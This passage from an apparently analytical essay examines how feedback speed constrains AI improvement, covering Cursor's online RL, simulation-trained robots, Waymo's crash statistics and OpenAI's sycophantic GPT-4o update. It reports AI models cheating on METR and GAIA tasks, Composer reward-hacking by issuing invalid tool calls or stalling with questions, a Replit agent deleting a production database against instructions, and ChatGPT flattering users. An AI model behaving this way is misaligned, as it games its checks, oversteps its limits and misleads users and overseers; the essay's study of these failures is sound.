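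Cheating can matter more than any of these errors, and a fast evaluator rewards it until somebody notices. In June 2026, METR (2026) found that its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated attempts in which the model had cheated. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. Princeton's researchers had a similar problem with GAIA, where some agents went straight to websites that hosted the answers.

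*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newest results, which include longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding.

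### Retraining on live use

Coding companies don't have to rely on tests written in advance, because their users react to the AI's work all day. This is the best reply to the argument that slow feedback limits how fast coding AI can become reliable. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has used its users' reactions this way.

Cursor's Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept with one keystroke. It handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the company trains it on these reactions. In a simplified version of their scheme, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

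0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gains from a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Releasing a version and collecting data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted its suggestions at a 28% higher rate.

Cursor then applied a similar method to Composer, an agent that carries out whole coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a round that takes about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that language models process) from users' sessions and turns the users' reactions into rewards. It then updates the model, checks for setbacks on benchmarks, and releases the new version. In a live comparison, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%,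 and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

A company whose system learns from real work in five-hour rounds could complete about 1,750 rounds a year, compared with four if every round took 90 days. Learning from live use also avoids the need to simulate the person using the computer, which Jackson and colleagues say is harder than simulating the computer itself.

The model also learned to earn rewards without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a penalty. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a question, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The number of edits would have fallen sharply if the team hadn't noticed the trend and changed the reward.

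Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is easier to catch with real users than in a simulation, and that each case works like a bug report. That is plausible for these two cases, which soon showed up in the product's statistics, but less so for code that looks right and fails months later. If a user accepts an edit with a hidden security hole, training counts it as a success and makes similar edits more likely. Whether an edit stays in the codebase is a better sign of quality than whether the user accepted it, but a flawed edit can stay for a long time.

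Training on more synthetic tasks doesn't solve this either. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2. In some, the agent has to rebuild a feature that Cursor removed from a real codebase, and its reward depends on passing tests. Cursor reports that creating tasks on this scale can lead to unexpected reward hacking.

Waiting for slower results would interfere with the training method. The method works best with data from the version it is updating, and Jackson and colleagues warn that older data makes training harder. Suppose Cursor waited 90 days to find out whether an edit had caused a failure. With a new version every five hours, 432 versions would have followed the one that wrote the edit. The company could still use the result to improve its tests or train a later model, but it would lose the quick feedback that makes the five-hour rounds effective.

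The delay may also grow as the agents improve. Composer currently gets a reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background and return to the user only every few hours or less often. Each reaction will then be more informative, because the user judges a complete piece of work, but reactions will be fewer and arrive later.

### Faults that remain after the first few hours

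Fast feedback works well for faults that appear immediately, even rare ones, as long as something records them. Tab handles 30,000 requests in under seven seconds, enough to infer a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 if none of them fails. Recording the faults is harder, because users' clicks reflect what they liked and are only indirect evidence of whether the code was correct.

Some rare faults are too harmful to learn about in this way. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live production database despite instructions not to. A company can look for such behaviour in copies of real systems, where a deletion does no damage, and require a person to approve dangerous commands. Rabanser and colleagues think coding assistants have spread despite their imperfect reliability because people review their work. But human review can also become the bottleneck,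 as it has at Anthropic.

Faults that reviewers catch take longer to find than those that tests catch, but usually not months. Other faults depend on conditions that have not yet occurred. If a booking program miscalculates fares on 29 February, a version released in December 2026 could run for more than a year before anyone sees the error. Software has an advantage over most other fields here, because a programmer can set the clock on a test computer to 29 February 2028 and find the fault in seconds, but a person or an AI has to think of doing this. The same applies to a sudden surge of customers or a change in another company's software.

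The slowest faults to appear are those that make later work harder. A program may do everything its users want and still have a design that makes each new feature slow and risky to add. Programmers find this out when they try to add one. Coding agents could shorten the wait by making a year's worth of changes to a copy of the program overnight, which would expose some bad designs early. But the agents would have to guess which changes users will ask for, and a design that makes those changes easy may still make the real requests hard to fulfill.

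## Robots trained in simulation

Most of a robot's mistakes are obvious immediately. A walking robot that misjudges a step falls within a second, and a gripper that closes too early misses the cup. Running trials is slow because each one occupies a real machine for as long as the movement lasts, somebody has to reset the scene afterwards, and a bad fall can break the robot. In the formula for the length of a round, the delay d is small, but so are m, the number of copies, and r, the number of trials per copy per day. A simulator raises both m and r.

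### How a robot learns in a simulator

A robot's policy is the program, usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings into motor commands. To train a policy for walking, engineers use a simulator that calculates how the robot's body responds to its motors, gravity and the ground. They run many simulated robots at once, rewarding them for moving at the requested speed and penalizing them for losing balance or moving jerkily. A learning algorithm adjusts the network towards actions that earned more reward. The engineers then copy the network to the real robot, often without any further training.

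*Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that practised in 4,096 simulations at once on a single graphics card. Even if each simulation ran no faster than real time, one hour would give the robot about 170 days of practice. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained walking policies for two models of humanoid robot in 15 minutes, also on one card (*Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*).

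No simulator matches the real robot exactly, so engineers give each simulated robot slightly different physics. For one humanoid, *PRIOR* (2026) lists a load of up to 5 kg more or less than normal, friction coefficients from 0.2 to 1.5, body parts up to 20% lighter or heavier, and a centre of mass shifted by up to 15 cm. Let ξ stand for one such set of values and J(π, ξ) for the score of policy π in that version of the world. Training then looks for the policy with the highest average score over all versions,

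E_ξ[J(π, ξ)]

A policy trained this way can't depend on any single version of the simulation being accurate. If the real robot's values lie inside the ranges used in training, the real world is another version of the problem the policy was trained on.

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, October 2026), a review of the field, notes that randomising over very wide ranges uses up simulated experience and can make a task needlessly hard. Randomisation also covers only what somebody thought to vary. In *HuMBLE* (2026), the robot's ankles were too stiff when the policy was first run on a real humanoid, so the researchers added randomly uneven ground to the simulator.

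### A drone that beat three champions

In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team built it. The drone had to fly two laps of a course with 11 gates, each with an opening 1.5 m wide, using one camera, its own motion sensors and no outside positioning system. It reached 100 km/h, and its best time was 16.56 seconds. Its policy was a small neural network with three layers of 64 neurons that sent commands to the motors 500 times a second. The team trained the policy in simulation, and for most versions varied nearly every physical parameter by 40% or 50% in either direction.

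The team's most reliable version, which was also one of the slowest, succeeded in 38 of 43 real flights (88%). The team attributes most of the failures to development work and hardware. Simulated lap times closely matched real ones, but simulated crash rates were much less accurate because the simulator did not properly model errors in the drone's camera-based estimate of its own position. The tournament win is weak evidence of reliability, because the organisers recorded no finishing time for either the drone or the human in the final.

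In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) raced up to four drones at once, again with policies trained entirely in simulation. Flying alone, their drone finished all 13 of its real runs, and its best time was about a second faster than a Swiss champion's. Finishing all 13 is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 21%.

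When four copies of a drone-racing policy that had practised alone raced each other in simulation, they all chose the same line and had an 85% chance of colliding at the first gate. Solo flying could not reveal this fault. Practice against varied opponents largely fixed it. With four autonomous drones, the new policy completed about 90% of the race on average, both in simulation and in reality. The simulated figure comes from 256 races, but the real one comes from only three.

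### Finding errors in the simulator

Seo and colleagues describe how engineers usually train a policy, test it on hardware, notice a mismatch, correct the simulator and train again, until the policy is reliable. When training takes 15 minutes, testing on hardware and diagnosing the mismatch take up most of each round.

Engineers can find some simulator errors before testing on hardware. *Booster Gym* (2025) describes policies that learned to walk in one simulator and were then tested in a second one, written by different people. If a policy falls over in only one of them, at least one simulator is wrong about something that matters. If both simulators omit the same effect, this comparison won't reveal it. Engineers can also change one parameter at a time until the policy fails, which shows which errors would matter but not whether the simulator has them.

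Other checks use real measurements but don't require the robot to attempt the task. *Booster Gym* sent a small command to a real joint, timed the response, and then trained with random delays of up to 20 milliseconds. In *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, policies transferred badly until the researchers added a model of the motors learned from recordings of the real robot.

Old recordings can also test a simulator. *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares each position in a real flight log with the simulator's prediction from one hundredth of a second earlier. The typical horizontal error was 9 mm. Over a second, such errors would add up to about 9 cm if they were random, or 90 cm if they all pointed the same way.

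These methods reduce the need for real data but don't remove it. Sometimes a little is enough. Luo and colleagues cite a case where researchers could correct a drone's dynamics model with about 100 seconds of flight. But an effect that is missing from every simulator and recording goes undetected until a robot encounters it.

### Why handling objects is harder

A racing drone should touch nothing, and a walking robot mainly touches the ground. A robot hand has to cope with friction, slipping and soft materials at the few points where it meets an object, and small errors there can make it drop the object. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, the other October review, adds that cameras often miss the decisive detail. A grasp can look good in an image when the object is slipping, and a part can look aligned when it isn't inserted deeply enough.

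RoboHarn-Evo, a 2026 system that Luo and colleagues review, keeps a robot's practical knowledge in editable entries outside its neural network. The robot succeeded in 41.7% of attempts at real tasks using knowledge gained only in simulation, and in 62.5% after it updated the entries from real practice. Another system, EmbodiRSI, builds simulations of the scenes where the robot will work and uses them to practise its weak points. It still needed some real data, but with only 10 real recordings for each part of a task it reached 83.1% success, compared with 75.0% for an approach that used 200.

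Some object-handling skills do transfer from simulation without practice in the physical world. A third system in the review, which was trained in simulation and not updated afterwards, succeeded in all 30 of its physical trials, enough to put its failure rate below about 10%.

A simulator can therefore replace real trials in training when engineers know which physical quantities matter and can choose ranges that include the true values. If the simulator omits or distorts effects that determine whether the robot succeeds, the robot still needs real trials, although simulated practice can greatly reduce their number.

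Proving that a robot is reliable is harder than training it. Running 30,000 simulated trials without a failure puts the failure rate in the simulator below 1 in 10,000. That limit applies in reality only if the simulator includes every cause of failure that occurs that often. The Delft drone's policy worked well in the real world, but its simulator had left out a cause of real crashes.

### World models learned from recordings

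Researchers can train a world model instead of writing all the physics by hand. A world model is a neural network that learns from recordings to predict what will happen after an action, such as what the robot's camera will see next. The robot then practises inside these predictions. This is attractive for cloth and clutter, whose behaviour is difficult to program.

Practice of this kind helped a system called PlayWorld, raising its real-world success rate on its best task by 65 percentage points, measured over 20 real trials per version. But when training continued, the imagined reward kept rising while real success fell, because the policy had adapted to small mistakes in the world model. Cursor's coding agent had exploited gaps in its reward in a similar way. Better predictions also don't always make better training data. In an experiment with a world model called DexTouch-WM, researchers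 replaced half of 200 real recordings with generated ones, and all three types of policy they tested scored lower in the real world.

One remedy is to retrain the world model on real attempts by each new policy. World-VLA-Loop did this for two rounds on two real tasks, and the success rate rose from 13.3% to 50.0% on one and from 26.7% to 53.3% on the other. The second round added 13.3 points on each task. The rounds had to run in order, because the second needed real attempts by the policy the first produced.

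### Practice on real robots

Learning without a simulator can also be quick, because short tasks give their results within seconds or minutes. The two reviews report these gains on real hardware:

| System | Task | Success before | Success after | Real practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLAC | Four handling tasks | about 30% | 90% | 200 attempts |
| RL Token | Installing a screw | 20% | 65% | Minutes to a few hours |
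| Practice Makes Perfect | Tasks for a robot arm, in one of two test settings | 53% | 93% | One to three hours |
| Learning While Deploying | Restocking a freezer | 92% | 97% | About 60 robot-hours, shared by eight tasks |

The most reliable system that Luo and colleagues cite, RL-100, succeeded in all 1,000 trials across eight real tasks. That puts its failure rate below 0.3% under the test conditions.

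Adding robots speeds up development, but less than proportionally. In a project called ENPIRE, AI coding agents rewrite a robot's training software and test each version on real machines. With eight robots instead of one, they reached the target roughly two and a half times as fast. The time fell from about five hours to two on a pushing task, and from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes on inserting a pin.

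More practice isn't always useful. Luo and colleagues describe a study in which robots collected their own training data for two to four rounds. The gains were modest and levelled off, and sometimes they reversed. If a robot keeps only its successful attempts, it mostly collects examples of what it can already do.

### Who decides whether an attempt succeeded

A game ends with a score, but a real robot needs a person, a sensor or a learned reward model to judge each attempt. Reward models make many mistakes. In one test that Luo and colleagues cite, 13 AI models judged 2,197 attempts. The best had a balanced accuracy of 77%, which is the average of its accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures. On assembly tasks with a lot of contact, no model exceeded 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

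Training can make such mistakes persist. In one simulated experiment, an AI agent wrote a program to check for success and kept using it. Of the 699 later attempts that the program marked as successful, 91% had actually failed. The agent's final success rate was 4.6%, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% in similar runs without that program.

Reward models also go out of date as the robot's mistakes change. A clumsy robot misses the object, which is easy to see, while a better one may lift it but squeeze too hard. Luo and colleagues recommend keeping the reward model fixed during each update, then testing it against new physical outcomes, correcting it and rescoring the old data. A system called RLER, which refits its reward model to the robot's own attempts between rounds, did 8 to 12 percentage points better on two real tasks than the same system with a reward model that was never refitted.

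Both reviews recommend that the final test use evidence the learning system cannot influence, such as separate force measurements or human inspection. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* warns that giving a second judge a different name does not make it independent. If both judges rely on the same camera view, both can miss that an object is slipping. A developer who follows this advice has to keep collecting real outcomes for as long as the robot is improving.

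### Resets, wear and the cost of trials

A robot that drops a part out of reach can't continue until somebody returns the part. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* points out that two systems with the same number of attempts may have needed very different amounts of human help. Automatic resets can make practice too easy if they return the robot only to convenient positions, because the robot then never encounters the failures it most needs to learn from.

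Restoring an earlier version of a robot's software won't repair a crushed object or a bent gripper, so Luo and colleagues want limits on trials in place before a new version runs. They also note that each update can invalidate safety checks designed for the previous version, which adds work to every round.

Simulated scores can also hide delays. Luo and colleagues describe tests of GPT-6 Astra in which simulated tasks involved 8 to 76 seconds of robot movement but an average of 55 minutes of computing, with the simulation paused while the model computed. On a real humanoid robot, the model spent about 90% of each run reasoning, and one attempt to handle an object took more than an hour.

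These burdens are greatest for recursive self-improvement, where the system has to learn which changes to its own training method work. Testing each change takes at least one round of learning that ends in physical trials. Luo and colleagues found no physical experiment that isolated a gain from recursion, although some software experiments had made the necessary comparison. Robots may still be able to improve recursively, but researchers have yet to run the right test.

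Time limits what trials can show, even with a fleet of robots. At two minutes per attempt, including the reset, 16 robots could make 30,000 attempts in under three days. But if the robots were nearly new, engineers would learn little about grippers worn by a year of use or sensors that have slowly drifted out of calibration. Running a few robots day and night would cause some of that wear sooner, but engineers would still need older machines to check that the faster wear resembled ordinary ageing.

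## Self-driving cars and the proof of rare failures

When a self-driving car misjudges a gap in traffic, the result follows within seconds, but the failures people care about most are extremely rare. Americans drive roughly 92 million miles for every road death, so a company needs an enormous number of trials to show that its cars kill fewer people. Running more cars supplies those trials sooner, which makes self-driving the best test of whether parallel trials can overcome slow feedback. Sceptics also cite it more often than any other case as evidence that the real world limits how fast AI can become reliable.

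### The RAND calculation

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, worked out how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove themselves. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. The rule of three, with miles as the trials, gives the distance a fleet must drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its own rate is no higher:

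3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would cover 21.9 million miles a year and take about 12.5 years. Ten thousand cars would take about 46 days. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Kalra, 2016) makes the same comparison and rounds the shorter time to six weeks. With the booking agent, ten times as many copies saved less than three days out of 93. Here, a hundred times as many cars finish in a hundredth of the time, because almost none of that time is spent waiting for the results of driving already done.

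A clean record of 275 million miles would show only that the cars are no deadlier than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the mileage for harder questions, all at 95% confidence:

| What the company wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for humans, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
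| The actual rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than for humans, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. In the third row, the test has a 20% chance of missing a real improvement. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before releasing the cars and would also need simulation, staged tests and pilot schemes.

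### Software updates and changing conditions

The calculation is for a car that doesn't change, but companies keep updating their cars' software. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, currently adds about 50 million driverless miles every three months. If it had to drive 275 million miles with each release, it would have to leave the software unchanged for about 16 months, even if it found faults in the meantime.

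Waymo instead pools the miles from all its releases, arguing that dividing them would leave too few for firm conclusions. That is reasonable if most updates are small or make the car better, but pooling could make a bad release hard to detect. One month's driving is about 6% of the total, so a release that doubled the injury rate for a month would raise the overall rate by only about 6%.

However, restarting from zero would be too strict. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher points out that developers always take many precautions first, and miles on the road add to that earlier evidence. The researcher's group has extended the mathematics to allow for changes in the car or its use. But the researcher warns that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that the confidence anyone can have after a safe record depends heavily on how much was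 justified beforehand.

The human death rate used as the standard also changes. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014. At 1.4, the required distance drops to 214 million miles. If 10,000 cars finished their test miles in 46 days, they would have driven in only one season, and a test in summer would provide no evidence about driving on ice.

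### Waymo's record in stages

In 2009 Google started the self-driving car project that became Waymo. By 2015 its 55 test cars had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode and had 11 crashes. At that time developers almost always kept a trained person at the wheel. According to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and started a small-scale service in Austin in 2024.

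| Date | Total driverless miles |
|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 1 million |
| October 2023 | 7.1 million |
| December 2025 | 170.7 million |
| March 2026 | 220 million |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million |

Waymo (2023) announced its first million driverless miles in February of that year, about 14 years after the project began. The company now drives that far in under two days. Its driverless total doubled about every five months between early 2023 and June 2026.

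Waymo's fleet had 4,000 cars in October 2026. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that the company wants 20,000 by the end of 2027. At today's average of about 140 miles a day per car, the larger fleet would cover 275 million miles in a little over three months. Kalra and Paddock's assumption of 600 miles a day per car was generous.

### How the comparisons with human drivers work

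Waymo's researchers have published two peer-reviewed comparisons, at 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles, and the company applies the same method to its current data. Waymo gives these rates per million miles up to June 2026:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

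The Waymo figures come from crash reports that the company must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. These figures include crashes that other drivers caused. The human figures come from police records and traffic estimates for the same counties, excluding freeways, and are weighted toward the districts where Waymo drives most. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so the researchers raise the human injury rate to compensate. They don't make this correction for serious-injury crashes or crashes in which airbags deploy.

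They also count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide with each other. That is one crash in 200 miles but two crashed vehicles, or one per 100 miles. A Waymo car that hits someone else's car after 100 miles has the same rate as each of those drivers, but it would look twice as bad if compared with one crash per 200 miles.

The method can't account for every difference between the cars' driving and human driving. Crashes are more common late at night, but the researchers lack data on human mileage by time of day. The main cities get little snow, so the record includes little driving in it. Remote staff help the cars in confusing situations, so the record partly reflects their help. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of the miles are now driven without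 a passenger, which leaves fewer people in the car to be hurt. Empty cars are unlikely to explain the whole difference, because airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that opened airbags fell by as much as injury crashes.

An independent analysis by IIHS supports the main result. It examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which left 64 for Waymo in about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to the company's own figure. The reduction in all crashes ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

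Insurance claims show a similar pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the overall driving population.

All these rates depend on mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily. Other companies don't publish theirs, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead, which requires no mileage data but doesn't measure how often the cars crash.

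The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. For rear-end collisions, the figures were 88 and 169.

### Why the record can't yet settle the question of deaths

Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even with no deaths over that distance, the comparison would have been barely convincing, and a single death, whoever was at fault, would have made it inconclusive.

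Waymo may need far fewer than 11 billion miles, because that figure assumes an improvement of only 20%. If Waymo's true death rate is 80% below the national one, it would have about an 87% chance of recording two or fewer deaths in 578 million miles, which would be enough to show with 95% confidence that its cars are less deadly than human drivers. It would reach that mileage around the end of 2027 at its current pace, or earlier with a larger fleet. The result would apply to the average of all the software releases used over those miles.

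Meanwhile, serious injuries serve as a stand-in for deaths. Waymo's percentages imply about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, compared with 58 for human drivers. Luck may have kept that count low, but the true reduction is probably still at least 85%. It would be surprising if deaths did not fall too, since many fatal crashes involve speeding, alcohol or distraction. The remaining doubt is about unusual failures that kill people without first causing many lesser injuries.

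### Passing stopped school buses

American drivers must stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In 2025 people began to report Waymo cars driving past these buses. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the school district in Austin documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta documented six. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing.

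NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025. Waymo told the regulator that it had finished a first software correction on every affected car by 17 November, and it filed a formal recall on 10 December. More than 3,000 cars had received the same correction within weeks, which no company could do with human drivers.

Finding out whether the correction worked took far longer. On 6 November 2026, almost a year after the update, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the regulator's filing as saying that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The inquiry, which is not yet a finding against Waymo, will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

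Neither side's statement shows how well the update worked. The period after the update was longer than the period before, and the cars were covering more miles, so most of the incidents could have happened after it even if it made each encounter with a bus safer. Judging that would require the number of encounters. Waymo's incident-free months since March are weaker evidence than they look, because they include the summer holidays, when few school buses run and more cars would not have helped.

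The crash statistics would not have revealed the fault, because a car that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone has not crashed. Waymo could have driven another 100 million miles with excellent injury figures and learned nothing about school buses from those figures, so somebody had to notice the violations and report them.

### What simulation adds

Engineers can simulate a stopped school bus even when schools are closed, and can repeat the scene a thousand times with the child stepping out at different moments. They can also test a new release before anyone rides in it. Waymo counts simulated miles as part of its cars' experience. It also compares their collision avoidance with that of a simulated human driver who is sober and already looking at the hazard, a standard that few real drivers always meet.

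The company's researchers have also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers with a simulated Waymo car. The car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The first result may come in large part from the car obeying the law, while the second tests its reactions. Replays provide evidence about fatal crashes without waiting for the car to be in one, but they include only crashes that human drivers had, so they can't show what new kinds of crash an automated driver might cause.

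Simulators can also estimate crash rates directly. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that fills the roads with realistic traffic and lets accidents arise by themselves. It ran Autoware, a publicly available driving program, through about 6,000 episodes, which took 936 hours on several servers. Autoware crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as a human driver. The program received perfect information about its surroundings, so the test covered its decisions but not errors in what its sensors detect.

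A crash every 240 miles is easy to measure. But for a car as safe as a human driver, ordinary simulated traffic would require the same 275 million miles as real traffic to provide evidence about its death rate. Engineers can reduce the number of miles by simulating dangerous situations far more often than they occur and then weighting the results to correct for this. Both the weights and the behaviour of the simulated drivers have to be based on data from real roads. If simulated drivers brake a little more promptly than real ones, the estimated death rate will be too low, however many miles are simulated.

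Waymo treats its road record as a check on its whole process for approving releases, of which simulation is one part. The cars' low injury rate is good evidence that the process works for common crashes, but it is a weaker check on the simulator itself. To test the simulator, Waymo would have to predict a particular release's crash rate in simulation and compare it with that release's rate on the road. Outsiders can't make this comparison because the public statistics combine all the releases. Whatever tests Waymo ran on the school-bus update before November 2025 evidently did not prevent the incidents that followed.

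### Slow feedback or slow learners?

Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor use self-driving as a case study of the speed limit. According to the summary of their argument in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, developers trained the cars through repeated rounds of practice, much as DeepMind trained AlphaZero, but the process took decades instead of hours because safety and practical constraints limited how quickly each version could learn. A chess program can play 44 million bad games without hurting anybody, but each version of a self-driving system must be safe enough for the road before developers can put it in 10,000 cars and collect the experience that improves the next version.

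Those who expect faster progress answer that the early systems learned inefficiently. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought argues that a much better learning algorithm must be possible, because people learn from a tiny fraction of the data that AI requires. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, which is 500 miles at 25 mph. Google's cars had driven 2,600 times that distance by 2015, five years before they entered public driverless service.

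The comparison overstates how quickly the teenager learns, because it leaves out the 16 years they spent learning to see, move and guess what other people will do. It still supports Davidson's point, because an AI could also acquire most of that knowledge elsewhere, for example from video, and would then need only a little driving practice. Waymo's history can't show how long such a system would take. The project began in 2009, before the main advances in neural networks, so nobody can cleanly separate the effects of slow feedback from those of immature technology in its first decade.

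A teenager can learn to drive with 20 hours of practice, but that practice proves little about safety. After 500 miles without a death, the driver's death rate could still, on that evidence alone, be as high as 550,000 times the national average. Society licenses teenagers anyway because earlier generations of them have driven billions of miles, which shows roughly how dangerous they are. A new kind of driver has no such history, so even if it learned in an afternoon, its makers would have to collect the evidence from the beginning.

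Waymo's later figures suggest that it has spent recent years more on proving its cars' safety and expanding the service than on learning to drive more safely. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* cites 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers at 7.1 million miles, while Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues give 85%. At 271 million miles, nearly forty times as many, the reduction was 82%. The comparison is rough because the service has spread to new cities and the method has changed, and the cars may have improved while their routes became harder. Still, the extra miles have narrowed the uncertainty far more than they have lowered the crash rate.

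Expansion to a new city shows the same thing. Waymo first sends cars with a specialist on board, then lets employees ride without one, and then admits the public. In Dallas and Houston, it opened to people on a waiting list in February 2026 and to everyone in August. The software could already drive in February. Waymo spent the next six months building up the service and checking that it was reliable, and a better learning algorithm would have saved little of that time.

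The need for permission is a separate constraint, and it explains much of what Narayanan and Kapoor describe. A company that ignored the danger could have put 10,000 unproven cars on the road and collected its 275 million miles in 46 days. If those cars were ten times as deadly as human drivers, about 30 people would have died, and the developers would have learned very quickly which faults were killing people. The law, the fear of lawsuits and the developers' conscience prevent this, but none of them limits how fast a machine can learn.

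Too much caution also leads to deaths if the cars are safer than human drivers. Waymo cites a RAND study which modelled the choice and found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones. The company has avoided both extremes by increasing the risk in steps. A few million miles were enough to show that injuries were rarer, which helped to justify a fleet large enough to study serious injuries, and that fleet will eventually drive enough miles to show whether deaths are rarer too. The steps have to happen in order because each one depends on public trust in the results of the last, and a bad crash at any point could set the whole sequence back.

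## Chatbot releases and the proposed waiting period between models

Waymo took more than three years to go from its first million driverless miles to 271 million. A chatbot company can expand much faster. In April 2025, OpenAI took two days to roll out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. A bad answer doesn't cause a collision, and the company can restore the old version within a day or so. But a chatbot's worst advice may sound excellent at the time, so testers can easily look for the wrong thing before a release.

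### The update that made ChatGPT flatter people

OpenAI explained what went wrong with an update to GPT‑4o in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and, a few days later, the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI monitored users' reactions over the weekend and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

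To train a new version, OpenAI has the model write answers to many prompts, scores each answer with several reward signals, and adjusts the model towards the answers that scored well. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for its models, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes related to the model's memory of a user and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

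An example with invented scores shows how two harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering answer 0.5, while user feedback gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If feedback has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the total scores are

candid: 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering: 0.5 + 0.4w

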